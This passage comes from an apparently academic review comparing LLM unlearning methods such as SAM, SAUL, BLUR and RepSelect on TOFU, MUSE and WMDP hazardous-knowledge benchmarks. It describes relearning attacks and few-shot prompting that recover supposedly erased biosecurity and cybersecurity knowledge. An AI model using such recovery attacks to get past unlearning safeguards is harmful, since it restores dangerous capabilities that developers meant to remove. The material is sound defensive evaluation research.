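The premise about distance holds only for brief relearning attacks. SAM clearly helped against relearning with one to three passes over a few texts, but not with 100 passes over most of the forgotten cybersecurity facts. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, after 100 relearning steps, a model unlearned using NPO with SAM also reproduced text from MUSE News almost as well as the original model.

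The premise about related facts fails for NPO with SAM when the knowledge comes from pretraining, but it may hold when SAM is combined with other methods. After the same long attack, MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM scored 28.5% on held-out cybersecurity questions, which is close to chance. A flat forget loss can therefore slow relearning, but whether the forgetting lasts depends more on where in the model it happens.

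## Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

Researchers who use forget-side SAM and Sharp Min–Max as baselines for a new method usually want to know which method does the least damage to a model's other abilities. The answer depends on how much each method makes the model forget. With almost any method, raising the learning rate or the weight on the forget loss makes the model forget more, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that this often ruins the model.

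Suppose method A reaches a forget score of 0.10 (lower means more forgetting) with a utility of 0.60, and method B reaches 0.02 with a utility of 0.50. B may be the worse method, or its developers may only have chosen a harsher setting. To distinguish these cases, evaluators can match forgetting by tuning both methods to the same forget score before comparing utility. If A's utility drops to 0.45 when its forget score is 0.02, B is better at that level, although A could still be better at another.

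Researchers can also hold utility constant and compare forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) averages the weights from before and after unlearning, and adjusts the mix until every method does equally well on material that was not meant to be forgotten. *GRU* (2025) uses this technique to compare methods at retention levels of 85%, 90% and 95%. The averaging needs no further training, but the averaged model being scored is not one that the original method produced. *Unlearning That Lasts* instead plots forgetting against utility and looks for methods that no other method beats on both.

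### SAUL: forgetting as a constraint

SAUL, the method of Choi, Yang and Park, makes the level of forgetting part of the training problem. L is the ordinary prediction loss, so a higher L on the forget set means more forgetting:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta\mid D_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L(\theta\mid D_f)\ge\alpha$$

The threshold α is the required forget loss. Once the model reaches it, training should only preserve performance on the retain set. Choi and colleagues describe the aim as forgetting enough but no more than necessary.

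They enforce the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that turns a constraint into an adjustable penalty. The penalty's weight is a multiplier λ, which here applies to forgetting and not to the retain loss. At each step SAUL changes it by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,[\alpha-L(\theta\mid D_f)]\big)$$

where μ sets how fast the multiplier moves. If λ is above zero, SAUL takes a forgetting step and then a retain step. If λ is zero, it takes only the retain step. The table shows an invented run with α = 10, μ = 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero.

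| Step | Forget loss | α minus forget loss | New multiplier | Forgetting step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 | yes |
| 3 | 11 | −1 | 1.1 | yes |
| 4 | 15 | −5 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | 18 | −8 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |

The model meets the target at step 3, but forgetting continues through step 4 because the multiplier takes time to fall. In the real runs, the multiplier can fall much more slowly. On the smallest TOFU task, Choi and colleagues used a multiplier learning rate of 0.001. With 40 forget questions, batches of eight and ten epochs, a run would have about 50 steps if an epoch is one pass over the forget questions. If the forget loss stayed 5 above the target throughout, the multiplier would fall by only 0.25. If it started at 1, as it did on MUSE Books, forgetting would not switch off during the run.

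SAUL also applies SAM to both losses, so it checks the constraint at the nearby weights where the forgotten text is easiest to recover:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)\ge\alpha$$

In practice, SAUL uses SAM's one-step estimate of that point. The protected distance ρ was only 0.001 on the smallest TOFU task, whereas a single optimizer step at SAUL's learning rate of 0.00001 can move the 1.2 billion weights by about 0.35.

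### What the threshold means

On TOFU, Choi and colleagues mostly set α to 10. If the loss is an average over tokens, this corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for each correct token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8, so the target is close to random guessing. A model trained without the forget set would have a much lower loss, because it could still predict ordinary English and copy names from the question. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports an average answer probability of 0.166 for such a model. If that is the usual per-token figure, the model's loss is around 2.

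The threshold also has no fixed meaning across tasks. Choi and colleagues had to search for each value, as they would have for an ordinary weight on the forget loss, and used 0.0015 for WMDP, 55 for MUSE Books and 40 for MUSE News.

They propose a version in which α is easier to interpret. For each answer token they compute the margin m, which is the probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. The model's top choice is wrong when m is negative. They then define

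$$\phi(m)=1-\log\big(1+e^{m/\tau+1}\big)$$

which is never higher than 1 for a wrong token and never higher than 0 for a correct one. With τ = 0.1, a margin of −0.5 gives 0.98 and a margin of 0.5 gives −5. Taking the highest value in each answer and averaging over the forget set gives a lower limit on the share of answers that the model fails to reproduce exactly. A value of 0.95 guarantees that at least 95% fail.

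However, an answer fails if even one token is wrong. A model that writes "specializes in biography" where the reference has "is a specialist in the biography genre" fails to reproduce the answer but still reveals the fact. The main experiments use the ordinary loss, and Choi and colleagues offer the margin version as a way to check the finished model.

### Separate optimizer states

Choi and colleagues train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. When forgetting and retaining share those averages, large forget gradients can shrink the retain updates. Suppose a weight alternately receives a forget gradient of 10 and a retain gradient of 0.1. Their typical size is about 7, so, ignoring momentum, the retain update is 1.4% of the learning rate. With separate averages, both updates are about as large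 as the learning rate.

Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) introduced this idea in *DualOptim*. In image classifiers, they found that forget gradients were much larger and more variable than retain gradients, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave unstable results when they changed the forget set. Adam, which AdamW builds on, was more stable, and separate momentum for the forget and retain losses also improved forgetting. They also proved that, under some assumptions, the worst-case variance of the weights is no larger with separate momentum than with shared momentum. Choi and colleagues use this technique alone as a baseline, Dual AdamW, and compare it with Single AdamW, which uses one set of averages for both losses.

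With separate averages, SAUL's multiplier λ mainly turns forget updates on or off. SAUL multiplies the forget gradient by λ before passing it to AdamW, which divides it by its typical size. If λ stays at 0.1 instead of 1, the gradient and its typical size are both ten times smaller, so the step stays the same. The size of λ matters only while λ is changing quickly.

### BLUR and PDU

Two other baselines also replace the usual weighted sum of the forget and retain losses. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives forgetting priority. It looks for model weights that minimize the forget loss (lower means more forgetting) and, among those, for the weights with the lowest retain loss. In the paper's NPO run on MUSE News, the forget and retain gradients mostly pointed in conflicting directions, so the retain update undid some of the forgetting. BLUR removes the part of the retain gradient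 that lies along the forget gradient.

For example, if the forget gradient is (1, 0) and the retain gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (0.4, 0.8), which makes 60% less progress on forgetting than the forget gradient alone. BLUR drops the −0.6, the part of the retain gradient that opposes forgetting, and moves along (1, 0.8). BLUR has no threshold at which forgetting stops.

Unlike SAUL, which controls forgetting directly, PDU (primal-dual unlearning), from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), controls damage directly by minimizing a forget loss while keeping the retain loss below a limit. The multiplier on this constraint grows when the retain loss exceeds the limit. After a longer first round of training, PDU alternates one step on the weights with one step on the multiplier.

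Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine a limit on retain loss with a different stopping rule. Their forget loss rewards uncertain predictions, but only up to a set fraction of the maximum entropy. Above that threshold, a token contributes no forget gradient, so forgetting can stop for one token while it continues for others.

### TOFU results

Choi and colleagues tuned most methods to a Forget ROUGE of about 0.03 or lower. To measure utility, they asked GPT-5.1 whether each model answer meant the same as the reference answer. The utility score is the harmonic mean of the percentages correct on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. The table gives this score for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. The original model scores about 81.

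| Method | 1% forgotten | 1%, with SAUL's constraint | 10% forgotten | 10%, with SAUL's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AdamW | 48.0 | – | 50.9 | – |
| Dual AdamW | 61.9 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Forget-side SAM | 55.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| PDU | 66.2* | – | 77.1 | – |
| BLUR | 71.4* | – | 79.5* | – |
| SAUL | – | 72.8 | – | 76.9 |

(* Forget ROUGE well above the target: 0.17 for PDU, and 0.28 and 0.33 for BLUR.)

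At 1%, SAUL has the best score among the methods that met the target. It leads Sharp Min–Max with the constraint by 5.7 points, mostly because it answered 68% of the questions about the remaining fictitious authors correctly, compared with 58% for Sharp Min–Max. Adding the constraint to the three baselines raised their scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Switching from one set of AdamW averages to two added 13.9 points, but only 1.3 on the larger Llama-3.2-3B.

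BLUR and PDU missed the target at 1%, so their scores aren't comparable with the other methods' scores. The model still answered 36% of the forget questions correctly after BLUR and 8% after PDU. Choi and colleagues ran BLUR with the settings from its original paper and did not tune it to the target.

With the 10% forget set, Sharp Min–Max beats SAUL with or without the constraint, and PDU, which now meets the target, matches it. Forget-side SAM collapses, with a model utility (the benchmark's own measure) of 0.15, compared with 0.60 for the original model, and the constraint raises it only to 0.17. Choi and colleagues give no GPT-based scores for forget-side SAM at this size.

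Sharp Min–Max's lead at 10% disappears when the questions are reworded. Choi and colleagues had a GPT model paraphrase all the questions and reused the same settings. The utility of Sharp Min–Max with the constraint fell from 82.0 to 50.8, SAUL's from 76.9 to 66.0, and the original model's from 80.9 to 69.5. PDU's utility was 66.2, again about the same as SAUL's. On questions about real authors, Sharp Min–Max with the constraint fell from 79% correct to 42%, while the original model lost only four points. On Llama-3.2-3B, SAUL also led on the original questions at 10%, by 83.9 to 77.8.

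The standard deviations across runs are mostly below two points in the 1B results, but they don't measure how much the results depend on which data is forgotten. The 1% task covers only two authors. The real-author score is based on 100 questions, so one different answer changes it by a point, and the harmonic mean gives extra weight to the lowest of the three scores.

### Is the target the right one?

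Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting shows which is best at that level, but a developer may not want that level. The table compares the targets in Choi and colleagues' experiments with the scores of a model that lacks the knowledge.

| Benchmark | Target | Model without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Forget ROUGE | 0.03 or lower | 0.41 |
| WMDP accuracy | about 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MUSE Books, KnowMem on the forget set | about 5 | 28.9 |
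| MUSE News, KnowMem on the forget set | about 30 | 33.1 |

The TOFU figure for a retrained model comes from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who use the same Llama model and 1% task. Wrong answers normally overlap a good deal with the reference answer, so a model must avoid even phrases like "the author's full name is" to score 0.03. This target therefore favors methods that make the model's answers about the forgotten authors very unnatural while keeping the rest of the model intact. The methods could rank differently at a target of 0.4.

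An example from Choi and colleagues illustrates the problem. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, the SAUL model gives a fluent answer with an invented name, while the Dual AdamW model repeats the word "experience". The SAUL answer looks like what a retrained model might write, but most SAUL answers must overlap far less with the reference answers than this one does. This answer shares about a fifth of the reference answer's words, in order, while SAUL's average overlap on the original questions is 0.04 or lower in the reported TOFU settings.

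### WMDP, MUSE and running time

On WMDP, all methods reached nearly the same accuracy on the hazardous questions, and the target accuracy is what a model without the knowledge should score.

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 0.637 | 0.440 | 0.581 |
| Forget-side SAM | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.414 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.535 |
| BLUR | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.540 |
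| SAUL | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.542 |

SAUL and BLUR are tied, since their MMLU scores differ by 0.002, which is less than the 0.003 to 0.004 they vary between runs. SAUL leads Sharp Min–Max by less than one point, and only forget-side SAM is far behind.

On MUSE Books, SAUL and BLUR had retain-knowledge scores of 48.3 and 48.4, compared with 39.8 for Sharp Min–Max and 39.0 for forget-side SAM. SAUL scored 0.8 on knowledge of the novels, below the target of 5, so it forgot more than required. On PrivLeak, where zero is ideal, forget-side SAM came closest to the retrained model at −2.1, followed by SAUL at −16.7, BLUR at −30.8 and Sharp Min–Max at −33.5.

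SAUL takes more computation than the simpler methods. Each step needs four gradients, two for each loss, and the algorithm computes the forget gradients even when the multiplier is zero. On TOFU at 10% with the 3B model, a SAUL run took 267 seconds, compared with 232 for Sharp Min–Max and 164 for Dual AdamW. Its peak memory was about 6% higher than Dual AdamW's.

### Separating the constraint from SAM

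SAUL differs from Dual AdamW in its constraint and its use of SAM. Choi and colleagues tested SAUL without the constraint, without SAM, and without either. The table also includes their Dual AdamW baselines, which should be almost the same as two of these reduced versions.

| Utility on TOFU | 1B model, 1% | 1B model, 10% | 3B model, 1% | 3B model, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUL | 72.8 | 76.9 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
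| SAUL without the constraint | 57.3 | 68.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| SAUL without SAM | 66.0 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| SAUL without either | 61.2 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.7 |
| Dual AdamW with the constraint | 64.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 |
| Dual AdamW | 61.9 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 74.5 |

With the 1B model at 1%, SAM without the constraint scored 3.9 points lower than using neither SAM nor the constraint. At 10%, it scored 16.4 points higher. The difference at 1% is fragile because nearly all of it comes from about six of the 100 real-author questions.

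The second difference may come from the reference point. SAUL without either part should be the same as Dual AdamW, and both used the same learning rate, yet at 10% they scored 52.3 and 67.5. The versions "without SAM" may have dropped SAM only on the forget side, since their published settings still list a perturbation radius for the retain loss. The running times are consistent with this, because SAUL without SAM took 221 seconds and Dual AdamW took 164, while a multiplier alone should add almost no time.

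Dual AdamW is therefore the safer reference. Compared with it, the constraint alone added 0.2 to 3.0 points across the four settings, while SAM without the constraint ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 6.4. Together they added 9.4 to 10.9 points. The combination seems to work better than its parts, but it also has more hyperparameters to tune, and the results don't explain why SAM should depend on the constraint. Perhaps SAM makes each forgetting step more damaging to related knowledge, and the constraint limits how many of those steps the model takes. Choi and colleagues could test this by reporting how often the multiplier reached zero.

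### How Choi and colleagues ran the baselines

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that scores for unlearning baselines are unusually sensitive to each method's settings. Choosing the wrong layer for RMU, for example, can by itself change its score substantially. Several choices in the SAUL experiments could have put forget-side SAM and Sharp Min–Max at a disadvantage.

Choi and colleagues ran Sharp Min–Max without the mask that Tang and Khanna use to split the weights between forgetting and retaining, so both objectives updated every weight. The comparison therefore tests a different method from the published one. The missing mask may not explain a low score, though, because the mask alone didn't help in the original image experiments.

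On TOFU, the baselines probably also used a different optimizer from SAUL. The search covered learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for AdamW and 0.001 to 0.1 for SGD. SAUL and Dual AdamW used 0.00001 at 1%, while Sharp Min–Max used 0.03 and forget-side SAM used 0.06, both in the SGD range. For forget-side SAM, Fan and colleagues had searched learning rates between 0.0000025 and 0.00001 on WMDP and used 0.00001 on MUSE. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, SGD made forgetting less stable than Adam did. Part of SAUL's lead on TOFU could therefore come from AdamW with separate averages, and running both baselines with the same optimizer would show how much.

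For forget-side SAM on WMDP, the radius was 0.000005, 2,000 times smaller than the original 0.01. It was the lowest value in a search that went up to only 0.0003, which excluded the original setting. At such a small radius, the method is nearly the same as its base loss, which was apparently RMU, judging by the settings. Choi and colleagues suggest that aggressive robustness on the forget side lowered the MMLU score. But a perturbation this small can hardly have made the model robust, so the learning rate or another setting is a more likely cause. The method's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.000 on all three tests across what should be five independent runs, while every other method's scores vary.

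The MUSE Books comparison isn't fully matched. According to the results table's caption, Choi and colleagues tuned only BLUR and SAUL to the target and left the other baselines at their default settings. The appendix instead describes a learning-rate search for all methods under the matched condition. It lists no perturbation radius for Sharp Min–Max on MUSE, so that baseline may have run without SAM. The paper also describes the MUSE Books results as single runs but reports standard deviations for them.

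There may also be a sign error in the constrained version of forget-side SAM. The paper defines its measure of forgetting, where larger values mean more forgetting, as

$$F(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)$$

and requires F ≥ α. Fan and colleagues also use a maximum, but in their method a high forget loss means less forgetting, so the maximum finds the worst case. Here it finds the nearby point where the model has forgotten most. If the loss near the current weights ranges from 7 to 12 and the target is 10, the maximum satisfies the constraint even though a short move brings the loss down to 7. The worst case needs a minimum, which is what SAUL itself uses.

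If ℓ_f were NPO's usual loss, where low means more forgetting, the constraint would work against forgetting. The constrained version did forget, with a Forget ROUGE of 0.02, so the code can't have worked that way. The error may be only in the printed formula. But if the code also used the maximum, this baseline's 2.4-point gain doesn't show what the constraint adds to worst-case forgetting.

### No relearning attack

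Choi and colleagues didn't run a relearning attack on any of the models. Fan and colleagues designed forget-side SAM to resist such attacks and accepted a small loss of utility in exchange. If methods are matched by forgetting before an attack, the comparison reflects the utility loss but not the added resistance. Researchers could account for both by matching methods on how much remains forgotten after a fixed attack. SAUL might do well on this test, since it also flattens the forget loss, but on TOFU at 1% its radius was a tenth of forget-side SAM's.

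Choi and colleagues acknowledge that SAUL protects only against small changes to the weights, which doesn't imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks. A model can meet a benchmark's criterion and still reveal the knowledge it was meant to forget under stronger prompting or relearning. They add that the best threshold may depend on the dataset, model size, share of data to forget and metric, and that too high a threshold can remove related harmless knowledge. They also note that much larger models may need a more efficient implementation.

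## Why the same baseline scores differently from paper to paper

Choi and colleagues found that forget-side SAM did far worse than the other methods on WMDP, while Fan and colleagues present it as a clear improvement on NPO. Yet both papers report almost the same utility for it on the same model, with an MMLU accuracy of 0.414 in one and 0.42 in the other. Fan and colleagues compare that figure with NPO's 0.44, and Choi and colleagues compare it with SAUL's 0.542. The base losses probably differed, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but the choice of comparison method can clearly make the same method look good or bad.

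### Four studies of forget-side SAM

| Study | Base loss | Model and benchmark | Radius and tuning | Attack | Verdict on SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | mainly NPO, also GradDiff and RMU | Zephyr-7B on WMDP; also MUSE | 0.01, from a search between 0.001 and 0.1 | one pass over 20 to 60 forget texts, or up to three over 20 | much harder to reverse than the base loss |
| Yan and colleagues (PRISM) | NPO | 7B models on MUSE; Llama-2-7B and Ministral-8B on WMDP | first-epoch checkpoint on Books; retain weight apparently 1.0, against 2.5 for NPO | 50 to 100 steps on 100 to 400 forget samples | forgets well, but unstable and less robust than PRISM |
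| Xiao and colleagues (MCU) | NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, the last two also with CIR | Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP and historical dates | no account of how they chose the radius | 30 to 100 passes over four fifths of the facts, tested on the rest | small and inconsistent gains |
| Choi and colleagues (SAUL) | apparently RMU on WMDP | Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU; Zephyr-7B on WMDP; also MUSE | 0.01 on the smallest TOFU task, 0.000005 on WMDP | none | low utility at equal forgetting |

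The first and third verdicts are compatible, because SAM can slow a short attack and still fail against a long one. Fan and colleagues' attacker sees between 20 and 60 texts in total, while Xiao and colleagues' attacker on the cybersecurity task sees roughly 160 facts a hundred times each, or about 16,000 examples. The texts also differ in length, so these counts are only a rough guide.

Yan and colleagues' results on MUSE Books fit with both. After 50 relearning steps, the recitation score was 3.5 for SAM+NPO and 3.2 for plain NPO, so SAM did not help. After 100 steps the scores were 15.6 and 20.6, a modest gain for SAM. The plain NPO model had recovered very little by step 50, so there was little for SAM to prevent. On WMDP, by contrast, relearning on 60 texts restored the NPO model almost to its original accuracy, which left a robustness add-on such as SAM more room to show a benefit.

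Choi and colleagues ran no attack in the SAUL experiments, so their results can't contradict Fan and colleagues on robustness. They also used Sharp Min–Max to remove a whole subject on WMDP, although Tang and Khanna designed it to remove particular samples. The comparison therefore tested neither baseline for its intended purpose.

The findings on utility are harder to reconcile. SAM had little effect on utility in Fan and colleagues' main experiment and on MUSE Books, but on the largest TOFU task the model lost most of its utility. The optimizer, the base loss and the required level of forgetting all changed between these experiments, so the results don't show which one caused the loss.

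### When the winner depends on the operating point

A method's operating point is the combination of forgetting and utility that it reaches at one choice of settings. Varying the settings traces out a curve, and the curves of two methods can cross. Suppose a model starts with an MMLU accuracy of 58% and two methods, A and B, give these results:

| Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU with A | MMLU with B | Better method |
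|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 | 54 | A by 3 |
| 35% | 55 | 53 | A by 2 |
| 30% | 50 | 51 | B by 1 |
| 26% | 41 | 48 | B by 7 |

A comparison that matches forgetting at 35% will favor A, and one that matches it at 26% will favor B, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions that are each correct at the level tested.

Which method does better still depends on the chosen threshold when methods are compared at equal damage instead of equal forgetting. If a loss of four MMLU points is allowed, A lowers hazardous accuracy to about 34% and B only to 40%, so A does better. At ten points, B does better, reaching 26% to A's roughly 29%.

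More training runs, each with its own random seed, make it easier to tell whether a small gap between methods is due to chance. If MMLU accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so B's lead at 30% could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

Tuning can also create a gap. Suppose that changing a method's settings makes its score vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. The best of 30 random settings will, on average, score about six points above the mean, so a method given 30 tries will look about six points better than an equally good one given a single try. A gap can also appear when a method inherits settings that suited something else, since a radius or learning rate that works with AdamW may fail with SGD.

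### RepSelect: the same disruption budget for every method

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, use a protocol that controls several of these choices at once. They measure disruption by how far the unlearned model's predictions have moved from the original model's on 128 held-out Wikipedia passages, and they set a limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\Vert\,p_\theta\big)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\theta_0}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}}{p_\theta}\right]\le 0.01$$

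Here θ₀ stands for the original weights. At the limit, a token drawn from the original model's predictions is, on average, about 1% less likely under the unlearned model. Each method trains for up to ten epochs, and the researchers keep the last checkpoint within the budget.

They then fine-tune that checkpoint for ten epochs on forget material that doesn't overlap the test questions. The score is the highest probability per token that the model gives to the correct answers after any of the ten epochs, which imitates an attacker who stops at the best moment. An automatic search tries 30 settings for each main method to find the lowest score after the attack.

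Sondej and colleagues' main comparison covers three models and five datasets. Two of the datasets are WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, one contains facts about real people, and the other two cover the habits of flattering the user and giving advice on abusing animals. Citing Deeb and Roger, they leave out TOFU and MUSE, where the facts to be forgotten come from fine-tuning. The whole comparison took 945 GPU-hours.

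The protocol tests their own method, RepSelect, which is related to CIR and MCU. It first fine-tunes a temporary adapter on the forget set so that any suppressed knowledge becomes active. It then adds up the forget gradients over one pass, finds the 512 strongest directions in each weight matrix's gradient and shrinks them before making a single update. For an input activation a, the shrinking step is

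$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

where vᵢ is a direction, λᵢ its strength (singular value) and λ_min the smallest of the 512 strengths. RepSelect does the same on the output side. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest therefore shrinks by a factor of ten twice, and ends up with a tenth of the weakest one's strength.

As with MCU, the reason for avoiding strong directions is that attackers use them. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared how much of each weight update fell in the 50 directions along which activations on forget text vary most. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attacker, 33% to 41% for the unlearning baselines and about 6% for RepSelect. (The shares refer only to the part of each update that lies in the directions they analyzed.)

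Forget-side SAM appears in an additional test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one dataset of biosecurity questions. The table gives the per-token probability of the correct answers.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| NPO+SAM, radius 0.01 or 0.1 | – | 15.6% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

NPO+SAM did slightly worse than plain NPO, but this is weak evidence on whether a flat forget loss protects forgetting. Within the budget, NPO lowered the answer probability by only 2.3 points, so SAM had almost no forgetting to protect. Fan and colleagues' NPO model had forgotten far more, but it also lost about 14 points of MMLU accuracy. The new result does show that NPO+SAM, at these settings, can't forget durably when it is allowed to do almost no damage.

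The settings also put SAM at a disadvantage because they were tuned for NPO and not retuned for SAM. SAM's score was the same at two radii that differed by a factor of ten, which suggests that the budget or the learning rate determined the result.

Loosening the budget is a good way to check whether curves cross. Sondej and colleagues varied it from 0.003 to 0.3, keeping the settings they had found at 0.01. RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, while every baseline in the sweep stayed above 11%. The baselines kept an MMLU accuracy between 0.68 and 0.72, close to the original 0.713, so even at the loosest budget they were less damaged than in Fan and colleagues' runs. RepSelect's accuracy fell to 0.494 at that budget. Its advantage is clear at low damage, which is what most developers would want.

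The size of that advantage is less certain because the search picks settings using the same attack and questions that produce the final score, and because the main figure averages the ten best of the 30 trials. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the comparison with the median trial, where RepSelect still leads. But RepSelect has only two settings to search, while NPO has three and SimNPO has four, so 30 trials cover RepSelect's range more thoroughly.

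RepSelect's reduction is also reported as 4 to 40 times larger than the best baseline's. Such ratios grow quickly as the baseline's reduction nears zero. On the biosecurity task, RepSelect's reduction of 13.0 points is 6.5 times NPO's 2.0 and about 11 times NPO+SAM's 1.2, though the two baselines differ by only 0.8 points.

The protocol also includes attackers who can only write prompts, and the researchers retuned each method for this test with five trials. Before the attack, an NPO model answered 13.9% of biosecurity questions correctly. With five example questions and answers in the prompt, this rose to 51.1%, almost the same as the 51.7% of a model without unlearning. RepSelect stayed at 0.1%. Measuring only accuracy on plain questions would have missed nearly all of the knowledge left in the NPO model.

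### Update-Matched Unlearning: can the model still learn?

A model may resist relearning because it has become hard to train on any task. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by fine-tuning each unlearned model on four new tasks: classifying news, judging sentiment, matching paraphrases and solving mathematical word problems.

They test Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learned in pretraining. On TOFU, they stop unlearning when the ROUGE score on the forget set reaches 0.197, the average score when questions are randomly paired with wrong answers. Choi and colleagues required 0.03 or lower. The two papers' TOFU results for forget-side SAM therefore come from very different levels of forgetting.

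The stopping threshold on FaithUn is an accuracy of 0.33, but every unlearned model in the results scores exactly zero. A model that lacked the facts would still get some multiple-choice questions right by chance, so a score of zero means that the models avoid the right answers or no longer choose an option.

The relearning attack trains the model on 10% or 30% of the available forget examples and tests it on the rest. The TOFU forget set has 40 questions, so the 10% attack trains on four at most. A separate attack trains on 1,000 general instructions that contain none of the forgotten facts. For each attack, Li and colleagues report the highest score over several learning rates and training lengths.

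Their own method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), starts from a model θ₀ that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. It simulates a relearning attack on a copy of the current model θ and records the weight change Δₖ after k = 5, 10 and 20 steps. It then minimizes

$$\frac13\sum_{k}\Big[\ell_f(\theta+\Delta_k)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0+\Delta_k}\,\Vert\,p_{\theta+\Delta_k}\big)\Big]$$

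where a low forget loss means more forgetting and the KL term covers retain text. Like TAR, the method trains the model to keep forgetting after an attack of several steps. The difference lies in the reference model, which receives the same weight change. If the reference stayed at θ₀, the KL term would penalize everything that the simulated fine-tuning had taught the model, including harmless things.

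An experiment with GradDiff on TOFU shows why a relearning test alone isn't enough. Both defended versions in the table used the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Forget score after the 10% attack (lower is better) | News classification after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| With defence, reference left unchanged | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| With defence, reference updated (UMU) | 25.0 | 85.2% |

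The two defences look equally good under attack, but only the second test shows that one of them made the model slower to learn something unrelated.

Li and colleagues include NPO+SAM as a baseline but don't state its radius or how they tuned it. On TOFU with Llama:

| | Forget score before the attack | After the 10% attack | Retain score | News classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 87.3 | 83.5% |
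| NPO+SAM | 19.6 | 22.6 | 81.6 | 83.6% |
| NPO+UMU | 17.7 | 15.1 | 89.6 | 86.1% |

SAM didn't make the model harder to teach, but it gave no protection either, because plain NPO already recovered nothing under this attack, as on MUSE Books. UMU lowered NPO's score after the attack by only three to four points across the four combinations of model and benchmark. The average reduction of 30.4 points in the paper's abstract matches only the results for the other three base methods. UMU also took 0.55 GPU-hours, compared with 0.15 for NPO+SAM.

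The four combinations shouldn't count as four independent confirmations. NPO+SAM's retain score is exactly 5.65 points below NPO's in all four, and its score after the 10% attack is exactly 4.41 points above NPO's in three of them. On TOFU, every forget and attack score for the three methods in the table is exactly 0.68 higher with Qwen than with Llama. Independent training runs would almost never produce such matches, and the paper doesn't explain them.

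### Shared code and missing baselines

Researchers can remove some of the variation between papers by sharing code. OpenUnlearning, which Dorna and colleagues released in 2025, is a common framework. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) use it to apply six methods to the same fine-tuned TOFU model with the same data splits. They also take four metrics from it: forget quality, model utility, the truth ratio on the forget set, and PrivLeak. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments in OpenUnlearning too, on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE.

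A shared framework makes it less likely that two papers compute the same metric differently or run different versions of NPO. Researchers still have to decide how many settings to try, when to stop and how hard to attack. Sondej and colleagues, for example, added their own disruption budget, search and attacks to the framework's baselines.

None of the baselines these three papers take from OpenUnlearning is sharpness-based. Gupta and colleagues fine-tune models with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. Sondej and colleagues use GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own adjusted predictions. They report SAM separately. Convenience may therefore be one reason many papers compare only with NPO, RMU and similar losses.

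Recent robustness papers differ in how widely they test SAM, and some omit it. Xiao and colleagues test it most thoroughly, combining it with every base loss they use. Li and colleagues add it only to NPO, although their largest gains are with GradDiff, RMU and KLUE (a method that updates only the neurons most closely linked to the target facts). Sondej and colleagues test it on one of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. Chen and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' method as a defence against relearning but do not compare Forget-Retain Pruning with it, only with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, RMU and selective pruning. SAM is also absent from the relearning tests of AGT-AO and the quantization tests of Wang and colleagues' method.

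Sharp Min–Max appears even less often. Of the papers compared here, only SAUL's includes it, and that version leaves out the mask that divides the weights. A claim to beat sharpness-based unlearning in general would therefore have very little evidence about one of the two main sharpness-based methods.

### What a claim of improvement must report

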